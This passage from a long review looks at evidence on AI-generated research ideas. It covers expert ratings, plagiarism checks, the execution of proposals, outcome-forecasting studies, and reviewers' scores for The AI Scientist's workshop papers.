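Some of that progress may be in presentation. The high-ranked proposals contained formulas, algorithms and detailed experimental plans, while many low-ranked ones read like abstracts. Between systems of similar strength, researchers preferred the longer proposal 55.8% of the time overall and 52.8% on novelty. These effects are small, but proposal length can differ greatly between systems. When the team adjusted for length, the new overall ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the original, so some systems moved but the broad order stayed the same.

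The five criteria also produced nearly the same ranking, with correlations above 0.95, but in the 2024 ratings feasibility was almost uncorrelated with the overall score. Part of the reason is that Ideation Arena's figures compare whole systems, and averaging a system's bold and practical ideas hides the trade-off between them. But the result would look the same if researchers simply liked the more complete proposal and rated it higher on every criterion.

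### When experts rate only how interesting an idea is

Newer models look much less impressive when the ideas are short and experts are asked a different question about them. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, asked 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate ideas from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). These judges had a median of 36 papers each and were more senior than those in most such studies. They came from 54 institutes, though all but six worked in the natural sciences, broadly defined.

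Each leader received up to 48 ideas from GPT-4 for joint projects with an unnamed colleague. The prompts included titles of both researchers' recent papers and, for two thirds of the ideas, a pair of concepts from a database that links topics across 58 million papers. The leaders gave 4,451 ratings. The average was 2.40 and the most common rating was 1, but a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5. The concept pairs made no clear difference to the ratings. Ideas closer to the leader's field got higher ratings, which may mean that ideas spanning distant fields are weaker or just that people are most interested in their own work.

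In a later and much smaller test, Gu and Krenn added human ideas and a newer model. Seven experienced doctoral students wrote 148 ideas for six group leaders in physics-related fields, who rated ideas without knowing their source. Human ideas averaged 2.47, GPT-4's 2.50 and GPT-5.2's 2.58, but none of these differences is statistically significant. Judging by the reported errors, the true gap between GPT-5.2 and the students could be anywhere from about 0.2 points in the students' favour to 0.4 in the model's.

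The students had ten minutes per idea and no internet access, so this was hardly a test against human researchers at their best. GPT-5.2's small gain over GPT-4 is more surprising. Each idea was only a title and a short description, which left little room for the technical detail that Ideation Arena's researchers rewarded. Newer models may have improved more at developing ideas than at coming up with interesting ones, but this test is too small, and too different from Ideation Arena in its fields and questions, to establish that.

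### AI proposals beside papers from 2026

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) compared AI proposals with a harder human standard: papers that researchers had released that year. Six models wrote proposals in four areas of computer science, using literature published up to the end of 2025. Eleven experienced reviewers judged 96 of the proposals and 96 papers from 2026. Each document got two reviews, based only on its title, abstract and a structured summary.

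The researchers converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Criterion | 2026 papers | AI proposals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | −11.3 |
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | −4.3 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | −8.7 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | −11.6 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | −20.3 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | −10.9 |
| Share of reviews that labelled it AI-generated | 39.1% | 86.5% | +47.4 points |

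The AI proposals scored lower on every measure of quality, but these did not include novelty. The closest measure was contribution, which also covers how much the work matters.

The averages combine models with very different scores. Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, scored far below the rest. Without it, the gap in contribution shrinks from 8.7 points to about 3, and the gap in overall rating shrinks to about 8. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, though only 16 of its proposals were in the sample. Several of the six models are small and cheap, so the results probably understate what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

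The gap in expected success is harder to dismiss, because it stays at about 17 points without Llama. Reviewers seem to have thought that the AI proposals were reasonably written and addressed worthwhile problems but often wouldn't work. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because researchers have usually dropped the ideas that failed by the time they finish a paper, and their abstracts normally mention results. A reviewer who reads that a method worked has good reason to rate its chances highly.

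Zhong and colleagues also separated proposals that overlapped with a 2026 paper from those that had no human counterpart. The gap in expected success was 15 points for the overlapping proposals and 26 points for the others, the group that should contain any good ideas that models found and people had overlooked. On this evidence, the AI ideas furthest from what people were doing were mostly weaker.

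### What is left of blinding

The reviewers in IdeaTaste didn't know the source of a document, but they could often tell. They labelled the AI proposals AI-generated in 86% of reviews and the human papers in 39%. The gap between these rates was still 46 points when a proposal and a paper overlapped in content. In the small test from the 2024 study, experts had done no better than chance at telling the two apart.

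This doesn't necessarily mean newer models are easier to recognise. In 2024, the organisers rewrote all the proposals in one style, whereas IdeaTaste reviewers saw titles and abstracts as well as standardised summaries. Gupta and Pruthi trained a simple program that could tell AI proposals from human papers 94.2% of the time using only the words in their titles.

Reviewers may give lower scores to work they suspect is AI-generated. They could also decide first that an idea is weak and therefore guess that a machine wrote it. Two of the published cases fit this second pattern. One reviewer gave a real 2026 paper 25 out of 100 and guessed that it was AI-generated, while another gave an AI proposal 75 and thought it was a human paper.

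The pattern of scores is only limited evidence of whether reviewers were biased against ideas that looked AI-generated. If they had disliked everything about such ideas, they would probably have marked presentation down heavily too, and they didn't. But many researchers now expect AI writing to be polished and hollow, and that expectation would produce the same small gap in presentation and large gap in expected success.

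The study also asked reviewers to guess the source of every document, which is the only way to find out whether blinding worked. But each reviewer judged at least 32 documents, so after the first they knew that some were probably AI-generated. Their false alarms suggest they were suspicious, although some of the 2026 papers really were written with AI help.

Attaching "human" and "AI" labels at random to the same documents, then measuring how much the scores change, would test whether reviewers' beliefs about authorship affected their ratings. Comparing average scores for documents they believed to be human with those for documents they believed to be AI wouldn't settle this, because reviewers may have based their guesses on quality. Without the random-label test, nobody can say how much of the 11-point gap in overall rating comes from the ideas themselves. The imperfect blinding still helped,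 since reviewers were unsure or wrong about many documents, but these ratings were not blind in the way the 2024 ratings tried to be.

### Asking experts to look for copies

Gupta and Pruthi, who were looking for copied ideas, deliberately did not blind the experts and told them to assume plagiarism. The experts named topics they knew well, and the generator used in the 2024 study wrote five new proposals for each of 12 of these topics. The expert on each topic picked three of the five to check. Two experts also checked 14 examples that other researchers had already published, including ten papers by The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that writes complete papers.

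The experts scored similarity from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method corresponds to a part of one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that a significant portion of the method came from two or three earlier papers. Whenever an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed.

Source authors responded about 18 documents. They upheld a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of them, which is the 24% reported earlier, and lowered the other six to 3 or below. So a third of the checked accusations didn't hold up. Some false accusations are to be expected when people are told to look for plagiarism. Counting the cases in which no source author could be reached would raise the 24% to 36%. Source authors aren't neutral either, since people can be quick to see their own work in someone else's.

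Ordinary reviewers miss such copies because a search for the new terms doesn't turn up the earlier work. "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" is the clearest case. It proposes building a "resonance graph", which is the same thing as the "weighted adjacency matrix" in the 2023 paper it matches. Both record how similar each answer is to every other.

Software also had trouble detecting copied ideas. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 known papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the copy 88.8% of the time when it saw a disguised proposal next to its source, but only 51.3% of the time when it first had to find the source through a literature search. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 it was given. Those were 2024 models, but it makes sense that people would also find it much easier to compare two papers than to know which two to compare.

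A newer hand check suggests that AI-generated ideas still often repeat existing work. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), annotators compared each AI-generated idea with 20 abstracts and decided whether any paper did substantially the same thing. Of the 45 ideas in the main group, they judged 28 to be new and 17 already done. The researchers had deliberately included ideas flagged by automatic checks, and after correcting for this, they estimated that about 60% of the full set of 400 were new. Only one person judged each idea, and the researchers described the work as "extremely strenuous".

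Neither study put human proposals through the same search, so neither shows that models reinvent old ideas more often than doctoral students do.

### Good ideas that are all alike

Even a careful search for predecessors checks only one idea at a time. Reviewers in the 2024 study each read at most seven ideas, and those in Ideation Arena saw two at once. They may find an idea fresh because it connects two separate lines of research, but they would not if it were the thirtieth such idea they had read in a row.

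Chen, Zhao and Cohan sorted ideas by type and found that models propose connections of this kind several times as often as people do in published papers. The preference remained when they tried other prompts, so the wording of the original instruction probably wasn't the main cause. Turning on the models' reasoning mode strengthened the preference. The share of ideas motivated by connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

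They then had a model reduce each idea to one sentence and looked at the main verb. The verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of ideas from the two models they examined and 2.4% of human ideas. People were about ten times as likely as the models to propose replacing something, which usually means identifying a particular part of a method that doesn't work. Given the same background papers, the two models' ideas were also closer to each other than either was to the idea in the human paper.

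Part of this sameness is easy to reduce by giving each copy of a model its own topic. IdeaTaste scored proposals out of 100 on how little they shared with similar ones. Human papers on machine learning systems scored 85. Qwen3.8-27B scored 32 when it could choose what to work on and 74 when each copy received its own topic.

Language models did the sorting and matching in both analyses, and people checked samples, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The similarity among ideas matters most when a laboratory asks for a thousand ideas and expects them all to be different.

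### Has the novelty advantage held?

In the most direct later test of novelty, by contrast, experts preferred research questions from real papers to AI-generated ones, while AI judges preferred the AI-generated ones. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested research questions instead of full proposals. It used a model to reconstruct the questions behind 746 recent computer science papers and had models propose others from the same background literature. The experts also found many AI questions narrow or too closely tied to a single earlier paper.

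That result is consistent with the one from 2024, because the human ideas were much stronger this time. The source papers were among the 10% most cited in their subfields, and all had appeared in a conference or journal. Models' ideas could seem more novel than ideas people wrote on request in an afternoon, but less novel than the questions behind successful papers.

Gu and Krenn's small test is closer to the 2024 design, since people wrote ideas on request and the raters were blind. It showed no clear difference in how interesting the ideas were, but interest is closer to excitement than to novelty. IdeaTaste doesn't score novelty, and Ideation Arena includes no human ideas for comparison.

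No like-for-like test has confirmed or refuted the advantage. But the case is now weaker for the broader claim that language models are better than researchers at finding new things to study. Reviewers judging novelty miss some close predecessors and can't detect repetition across a large set of ideas, and the advantage doesn't appear when the human ideas come from good published work. A fair repeat would need a current model and human ideas written under the same conditions as in 2024.

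## What happened when the ideas were carried out

Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each carry out one idea from the 2024 comparison, and new reviewers then judged the finished projects. They released the study in June 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026. The AI ideas' large initial lead over the human ones disappeared, but it is much less certain that the AI ideas ended up worse.

### Keeping the ideas intact

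The organisers gave 24 participants an AI idea and 19 a human one. Each participant had three months to carry out the idea. Participants could keep their projects and publish them, and several did. The organisers had publicly registered their hypotheses and design beforehand, which made it harder to pick whichever comparison looked best afterwards.

Participants had to leave the method as proposed, though they could change details of the experiments. Otherwise, a good researcher given a weak idea would want to fix it, and the reviews would partly measure the fix. Participants listed every change they wanted, and the organisers checked the lists. One participant found an idea so vague that they had to invent the method, so the organisers stopped that project and excluded it.

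The 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, without knowing where the ideas came from. After giving their overall score, they saw an outline of the original idea and rated how faithfully the project had followed it. Human ideas averaged 6.48 out of 10 for faithfulness and AI ideas 6.42. Code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 for both. These scores show no sign that the people carrying out the projects took more care over one kind of idea than the other.

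The person who carries out an idea can contribute a lot to the result, even when they follow the proposal faithfully. One human idea was to use several copies of a model to screen questions and answers so that a chatbot would act as if it had never learned about a dangerous subject. The proposal included sample instructions for most of the copies. The participant who carried it out also used DSPy, a program that tries many versions of an instruction and keeps the best. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, the system with plain instructions cut accuracy from 70.9% to 32.0%, and DSPy lowered it to 26.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The project's overall score of 5.3 was the highest among the eight examples that Si and colleagues published, and some of the credit belongs to whoever thought of using DSPy. Random assignment should spread such help evenly between the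 two groups, but it may not spread it very evenly with only 43 projects.

Who carries out an idea probably matters more when the idea is less precise. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had two AI models each carry out the same 66 ideas, and 58 of them gave nearly the same result both times. But those were mostly specific changes to working code. When an idea left choices open, such as which extra data to use, the two models in effect ran different experiments.

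### The fall and the final scores

The table compares each group's average before and after execution. It counts each idea once.

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| *Change* | −0.01 | +0.08 | −0.05 | −0.63 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
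| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |
| *Change* | −1.05 | −1.76 | −1.88 | −1.98 |
| p, difference between the changes | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| p, difference between the final scores | 0.586 | 0.175 | 0.266 | 0.175 |

An idea's ideation–execution gap is its execution score minus its ideation score. Scores fell significantly more for AI ideas than for human ideas on all four criteria. This comparison can detect a difference with only 43 projects because it measures each idea against its own earlier score, which reduces the effect of initial differences in quality between ideas.

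The comparison of final scores is a separate, weaker result. Human ideas scored higher than AI ideas on every criterion, but none of the differences was significant. When Si and colleagues treated all 181 reviews as separate data points, human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall. This analysis has the same flaw as counting reviews in the 2024 study. These tests were also one-sided, which means they look for a difference in only one direction and so give about half the usual p-value. Si and colleagues concluded that they could not confirm their registered hypothesis that the final scores would differ.

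After execution, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell 1.83 points more than the human ideas' scores, which is the sum of the AI ideas' lead before execution (1.17) and the human ideas' lead afterwards (0.66). Almost two thirds of the difference therefore comes from the AI ideas' higher ratings in the 2024 review. For novelty, the share is more than four fifths. The large gap is mainly evidence that experts overrated the AI ideas as proposals.

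Both groups averaged below 4 on the overall scale, where a 4 means "Ok but not good enough" for a major conference.

### How much of the fall could be luck?

An unusually high score for an idea is often partly due to the luck of getting generous reviewers. New reviewers will tend to score the idea closer to the average even if it hasn't changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

It could matter here because the executed AI ideas had scored higher in 2024 than AI ideas in general. Si and colleagues did not estimate the effect. The rough calculation below is not theirs, but it uses the averages they published for both studies.

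| Criterion | Executed AI ideas, 2024 score | All AI ideas ranked by Claude | All AI ideas picked by hand | Fall after execution | Part of the fall that luck could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 5.62 | 5.78 | 1.05 | up to 0.16 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 5.18 | 5.45 | 1.76 | up to 0.47 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 5.48 | 5.57 | 1.88 | up to 0.52 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.83 | 5.32 | 1.98 | up to 0.55 |

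The last column assumes, as an extreme case, that the executed ideas were no better than the rest and that their whole lead was luck. It also uses whichever of the two AI averages makes the share due to luck larger. Even so, luck explains only about 15% of the fall in novelty and a little over a quarter of the other three falls.

Luck could explain more of the difference between the changes in AI and human scores, because the 19 executed human ideas had been slightly unlucky. They had scored 0.27 points below the average human idea on expected effectiveness, so their scores would be expected to rise a little. Together with the AI ideas' good luck, this could account for up to 0.79 of the 1.83-point difference on effectiveness. With the most generous allowance for luck on every criterion, AI ideas would still have fallen clearly further than human ideas on excitement, but the other three differences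 would be borderline or not significant.

That allowance for luck is probably too generous. Only about one in a hundred random draws of 24 AI ideas would beat the average this clearly on expected effectiveness, so something other than luck may have contributed. One possibility is topic, since participants chose their own. Ideas on social bias and safety made up a third of the executed AI ideas but less than a fifth of each AI group in 2024. If the ideas on those topics really were better, part of the lead was real, and luck explains less of it than the allowance assumes.

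Claude's ranking of its own ideas and Si's hand-picking don't add to the problem, because both happened before reviewers scored any ideas. The comparison of final scores, which was inconclusive, avoids the problem altogether because it doesn't depend on how lucky an idea's scores were in 2024.

### What the executors changed

Participants made an average of 3.1 kinds of change to each AI idea and 2.9 to each human idea, so the amount of change probably doesn't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell.

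The kinds of change differed between AI and human ideas. Eighteen of the 24 AI ideas needed a different dataset, compared with 11 of the 19 human ones, and 13 AI ideas but only five human ones needed a different way of measuring success. Some of the AI's plans could not have worked as written. One relied on a dataset that does not exist, and another proposed to study how language varies between social groups using two text collections that don't record who the speakers are. Human ideas more often lacked detail. Participants had to fill in the wording of prompts for 13 human ideas, compared with seven AI ideas.

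The most consequential change was that participants replaced human judges with automatic scoring in six AI ideas and no human ones. These proposals had promised to recruit experts or native speakers to judge the results, which would have taken too long and cost too much. For one of them, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", the plan to use native speakers had been a major reason for its high excitement score. A reviewer of the finished project complained that without human judges it was hard to tell whether the method helped.

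It is hard to say whether this was unfair to the AI. The idea lost something reviewers had liked, but the instructions had asked for projects that were feasible within three months, so the plan's impracticality was part of the problem. Either way, this barely affected the result. When Si and colleagues removed the six ideas, the remaining AI ideas' scores fell slightly more, for example by 1.92 instead of 1.88 on effectiveness.

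### What reviewers had assumed

A better explanation is that reviewers of the proposals had assumed the experiments would succeed. One reviewer of "Conceptual Pivot Prompting", an AI idea for reducing social bias, wrote that the outcome was hard to predict, but that the paper would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments were thorough and successful. The finished project averaged 4.0 overall.

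Once they had results, almost all reviewers discussed how well the method had worked. One gave "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low score because it did little better than simply asking a model to be empathetic. Reviewers also noticed problems that had been easy to miss in a plan. "Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting" compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, and "Adaptive Contextual Pruning" required a lot of computation.

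The correlation between the effectiveness score and the overall score was 0.64 for proposals and 0.65 for finished projects, which suggests that reviewers cared about as much whether a method worked at both stages. When they scored the proposals, however, they had to guess how well each method would work.

This explanation is incomplete, though, because reviewers presumably also assumed that the human ideas would work, and those kept their effectiveness score. The assumption may have raised the AI ideas' scores more, since they proposed bolder methods and more elaborate experiments, which were less certain to succeed. The human ideas tended to be small changes to known methods, and their results were about as modest as reviewers in 2024 had expected.

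A disappointing result does not make an idea less new, so the fall in the AI ideas' novelty score needs another explanation. It seems likely that reviewers' general opinion of a project influenced its novelty score, because when an idea's overall score fell, its novelty score usually fell too (the correlation between the two changes is 0.81). If so, some of the AI ideas' original advantage in novelty may also have come from general enthusiasm. Newer papers are a less likely explanation. Reviewers of the finished projects could count papers published up to December 2024 as earlier work, so a few may have found predecessors that did not exist when the first reviewers looked, but this applied equally to human ideas, whose novelty score didn't change.

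### Dropouts, hours and a narrow field

Of the 66 people who joined the execution study, 23 did not finish. Si and colleagues attributed this to personal reasons, except in the case of the one vague idea, but people whose method isn't working may also cite personal reasons for quitting. Dropouts would bias the comparison if people found one kind of idea easier to abandon than the other. This could have removed the worst AI ideas or the worst human ones, and there is no good way to tell which.

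Participants worked an average of 112.6 hours on human ideas and 93.7 on AI ideas. Those who worked on AI ideas may have been faster, since they had more experience, with a median of 11 papers against five, and knew their topics slightly better. They may also have stopped earlier because the results were poor, in which case the shorter hours were a result of the weak ideas and not the cause of their low scores. The equal ratings for code quality suggest that participants worked about as carefully on both kinds of ideas.

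The reviewers were not told which ideas came from AI, and the review form did not ask them to guess. The AI ideas kept their distinctive titles, and by 2025 many researchers had read a lot of chatbot prose. If reviewers had become better at spotting AI ideas since 2024 and rated them lower for that reason, this would have added to the fall in the AI ideas' scores.

All the ideas were about prompting, so the result may not hold for research that needs large amounts of data or new ways of training models. The AI ideas also came from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an update, though it replaced the human executors with AI. A model proposed ideas, wrote the code and ran the experiments, then used the results to propose more ideas. On one task, teaching a small model mathematics, the best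 of 500 ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment had reached 68.8%. On another task, training a small language model quickly, the best AI idea cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the human record was 2.1 minutes.

This shows that newer models can produce ideas that work, at least when they get hundreds of tries and a clear score to aim for. It doesn't show whether their typical idea has improved, because the headline figures are for the best idea in each search, and the winning result in mathematics came partly from careful tuning of settings. Blind reviewers also didn't compare the results with those of human ideas. A real repeat of the 2025 study would need to test typical ideas and include that blind comparison.

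### Could experts have seen it coming?

Experts showed little ability to recognise which proposals would succeed, since the ideas they scored highly in 2024 hardly led to better projects. For AI ideas, the correlation between ideation and execution scores was 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.09 for the overall score and −0.32 for excitement. For human ideas, the figures were 0.02, 0.16 and 0.21.

Si and colleagues call the correlation of −0.32 moderately negative, which would mean that more exciting AI ideas tended to turn out worse. But with only 24 ideas, a correlation has to be above about 0.40 or below about −0.40 to be statistically significant, so this one could easily be due to chance. Noise in the scores also weakens correlations. If half the variation in each set of scores were noise, even reviewers with perfect foresight would produce a correlation of only about 0.5.

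A more direct test is to ask experts to make predictions that can be checked. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods that a published paper had compared on at least three benchmarks (standard tests). They removed the results and asked experts which method had scored better on more of the benchmarks. The experts were 25 NLP researchers, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each pair. On 45 pairs, their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 other comparisons and let it look up older papers. It was right 64.4% of the time.

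The model got 29 pairs right and the experts got 22. With so few pairs, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 77%, and the experts' from 35% to 63%. A team made up of the best expert on each topic would have got 27 right, but Wen and colleagues could pick that team only after marking the answers, which inflates its score.

The experts' answers also show little sign of shared knowledge. Experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues note is similar to agreement among conference reviewers. But if each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, five people choosing their answers by coin toss would agree with their majority 69% of the time.

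The trained model did better on the full set of 1,585 test pairs, scoring 77.0%. GPT-4.1, one of the untrained models, scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues say the untrained models did no better than guessing, but this may be too harsh, because they counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right method in both orders of the pair. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%. The experts did not have to pass this double check.

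Wen and colleagues also tested their model on projects from the execution study, which were unpublished at the time. The model correctly predicted whether the new method had beaten the established one in 21 of 33 cases. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. If most of the new methods lost, always predicting a loss would also have scored well.

### Models as forecasters

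The idea that language models might predict results better than experts goes back to BrainBench, a neuroscience test described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took abstracts from recent journal articles and made a second version of each with a different result. On average, 171 neuroscientists picked the real abstract 63.4% of the time, and the models did so 81.4% of the time. Answers from neuroscientists who rated themselves among the most expert on an item were right only 66.2% of the time.

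Luo and colleagues measured how surprising each version was to a model and counted the less surprising one as its choice, rather than asking the model a question. A model could do well at this by detecting odd wording in an edited sentence, without understanding the experiment. But the models did much worse when given only the altered sentences, so they were also using the background and methods. Still, picking the true result from two written versions is easier than predicting it from a plan. Wen and colleagues point out that even a small model can exceed 80% on BrainBench after some training.

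Training also helped in a later study of machine learning ideas. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model far smaller than GPT-4.1 to predict which of two methods had scored higher on a benchmark. It was right 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5, on test pairs from the same field and years as the training examples. On newer results from other fields, the best trained version scored 49.1% and GPT-5 46.0%, where a model that guesses afresh each time would again score 25%. Most of the advantage from training therefore disappeared on the kind of ideas one would want to use the model for. The study did not test human experts for comparison.

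The strongest models of late 2026 can make useful predictions without special training. Bansal and colleagues gave five models a working program, its score and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. Some proposals were meant to improve the score and others to worsen it. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of the 269 proposals, and its predictions and the actual results shared about half their variance. All five models underestimated large changes in the score. The task was much easier than judging a research proposal, because the proposals were changes to entries in old data science competitions and the models could see the code.

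Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine learning experiments, with access to earlier results from the same project. They estimate that models have closed half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. They did not ask people to make the same predictions, but they had 24 experts compete with models at choosing which experiments to run, while a separate AI wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's result with less than half the computing time, though the true advantage could be from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Choosing experiments this way depends on learning from each result as it comes in, which people reviewing a proposal cannot do.

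Reading more doesn't clearly help models predict outcomes either. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents proposed small experiments, predicted the outcomes and ranked them. Their predictions were not measurably better than those of the same model given only the original paper and the finished plans.

Few studies compare models with people, and not all of them favour the models. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 advances in AI research. People were better at predicting whether, how and when an advance would happen. However, GPT-4o was already two years old, and the events had often happened by the time participants answered. Participants had to skip any they recognised, but this works only if they notice what they remember.

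### Checking ideas against later papers

Researchers can also evaluate ideas without experts or experiments. They give a model only the literature up to some date, have it propose ideas, and check whether anything similar was later published. Jiang (2026) did this in *HINDSIGHT* with 200 ideas from Llama 3.3 and 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025.

Jiang used an embedding model, as in the 2024 study, to match each idea with similar papers. Each matched paper $p$ then received a score

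$$h(p) = 0.6\,c(p) + 0.4\,v(p)$$

where $c(p)$ is its citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $v(p)$ is 1 if the paper appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea gets the score of its best match, or zero if it has none.

Half of the ideas came from a system that read earlier papers before proposing anything, and the other half came from the same model without any reading. In the first group, 81% of the ideas had a match and the average score was 0.297, compared with 42% and 0.119 in the second. When another language model rated the ideas directly, its ratings showed no difference in overall quality between the groups. Among the ideas from the system that read papers, those the rating model considered more novel tended to score slightly lower (a correlation of −0.29).

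This last figure adds only weak evidence that novel-sounding ideas fail, because the novelty ratings came from a model, not from experts. Scoring ideas by their resemblance to later papers also tends to give low scores to unusual ideas, including good ones that nobody has tried yet. Jiang acknowledges this as a conformity bias.

The scores also reflect impact less than the formula suggests. The median idea from the system that read papers scored 0.403. The conference bonus alone adds 0.4, so a typical good score means the idea resembled a paper at a leading conference, which may have had hardly any citations. The advantage from reading papers also depends on how strict the matching is, from 1.1 times at a loose setting to 3.8 times at a strict one.

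The dates are also a problem. Llama 3.3's training data runs to December 2023, six months past the date after which papers counted as the future, so the model may have been trained on some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate. Jiang wrongly describes these six months as a safety margin. One of the matches Jiang highlights is IP-Adapter, a method for guiding image generators, which came out within those six months, in August 2023.

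*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) ran a similar test and found that one model with a high match rate also made broader forecasts. A broad enough idea will eventually match something. Even a close match shows only that other researchers pursued a similar idea, not whether the model's version of the method would have worked.

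## AI-written papers sent to ordinary peer review

In 2025, three companies had conference reviewers judge papers written largely or entirely by AI systems, alongside papers by human researchers. Sakana AI and Autoscience sent theirs to workshops at ICLR, and Intology sent one to the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for research on language. All three companies reported success. These tests were more realistic than studies that use rating forms, because the reviewers were doing their normal job. But the tests involved very few papers, and the companies chose which ones to send.

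### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, ran the best-documented test with researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the University of Oxford. They used a later version of The AI Scientist, the 2024 system whose papers Gupta and Pruthi's experts checked for copying. *The AI Scientist-v2*, a technical report by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), describes the test. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), published in *Nature* on 25 March 2026, gives a fuller account. People wrote the *Nature* article, and the AI-written papers appear only in its supplement. The supplement accompanies a version of the article that lists the authors in a different order, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026).

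A person gives the system a broad topic. Language models then propose ideas, search the literature and drop ideas that are too close to existing work. The system experiments in four stages: it gets a basic version running, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and changes one part at a time to see which parts matter. At each stage it writes several versions of the code and runs them in parallel. It tries to repair the versions that crash and improve the ones that work, and a model picks the best one to start the next stage. Finally, the system writes the paper, adds references and revises the text after another model checks the figures. The whole process takes several hours, and sometimes more than 15.

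### The workshop test

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers on deep learning methods that had failed or disappointed. Its organisers and ICLR's leadership consented to the test, and the University of British Columbia gave ethics approval. Sakana AI explained in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that it and the organisers agreed on three papers to avoid overburdening reviewers. The team sent papers to no other venue, and nobody edited the text, code or figures.

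Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. Sakana AI's project page, *The AI Scientist* (2025), lists the scores for the three AI-generated papers.

| Subject of the AI-written paper | Scores out of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A training penalty meant to help networks generalise | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
| Detecting crop pests in images | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |
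| How wrong labels affect a model's confidence | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

The first paper ranked in roughly the top 45% of submissions, which Sakana AI later described as scoring higher than 55% of the human-written papers. The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions, so the paper was comfortably above the acceptance cutoff but not exceptional.

The workshop never formally accepted the paper. The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any successful paper, because researchers had not yet decided whether AI-written work belongs in the scientific record. The organisers therefore skipped the meta-review, and Sakana AI acknowledged that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper. The organisers later told the team that they would very likely have accepted it.

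Two of the successful paper's three reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews. One gave it a 7 and was fairly confident. The other gave it a 6 but chose a confidence level that means the reviewer quite likely missed central parts of the paper. Reviewers disagreed about whether the pest paper was good, giving it scores from 3 to 7.

### What the reviewers missed

The successful paper is about an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads its input one symbol at a time. The network was trained to work out expressions such as "3+4". The AI Scientist added a training penalty for large changes in the network's internal state from one symbol to the next. The penalty was meant to help the network with combinations it had never seen, but the AI Scientist reported that it didn't.

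Sakana AI's team then reviewed the paper and its code in more depth. They gave it 5 out of 10 by workshop standards and 4 by conference standards, and concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for ICLR's main conference. Their AI reviewer also rejected all three by conference standards.

Some of the errors they found were embarrassing but minor, such as crediting the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it. Others changed what the paper meant. According to the text, adding attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, made little difference, but a figure in the paper shows accuracy rising from about 85% without attention to 100% with it. The text also describes a penalty on the network's hidden states, which serve as its running memory, but the code applied the penalty to the embeddings, the numbers that represent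 each input symbol. One workshop reviewer called constraining the hidden states an interesting idea, although the experiment hadn't done this.

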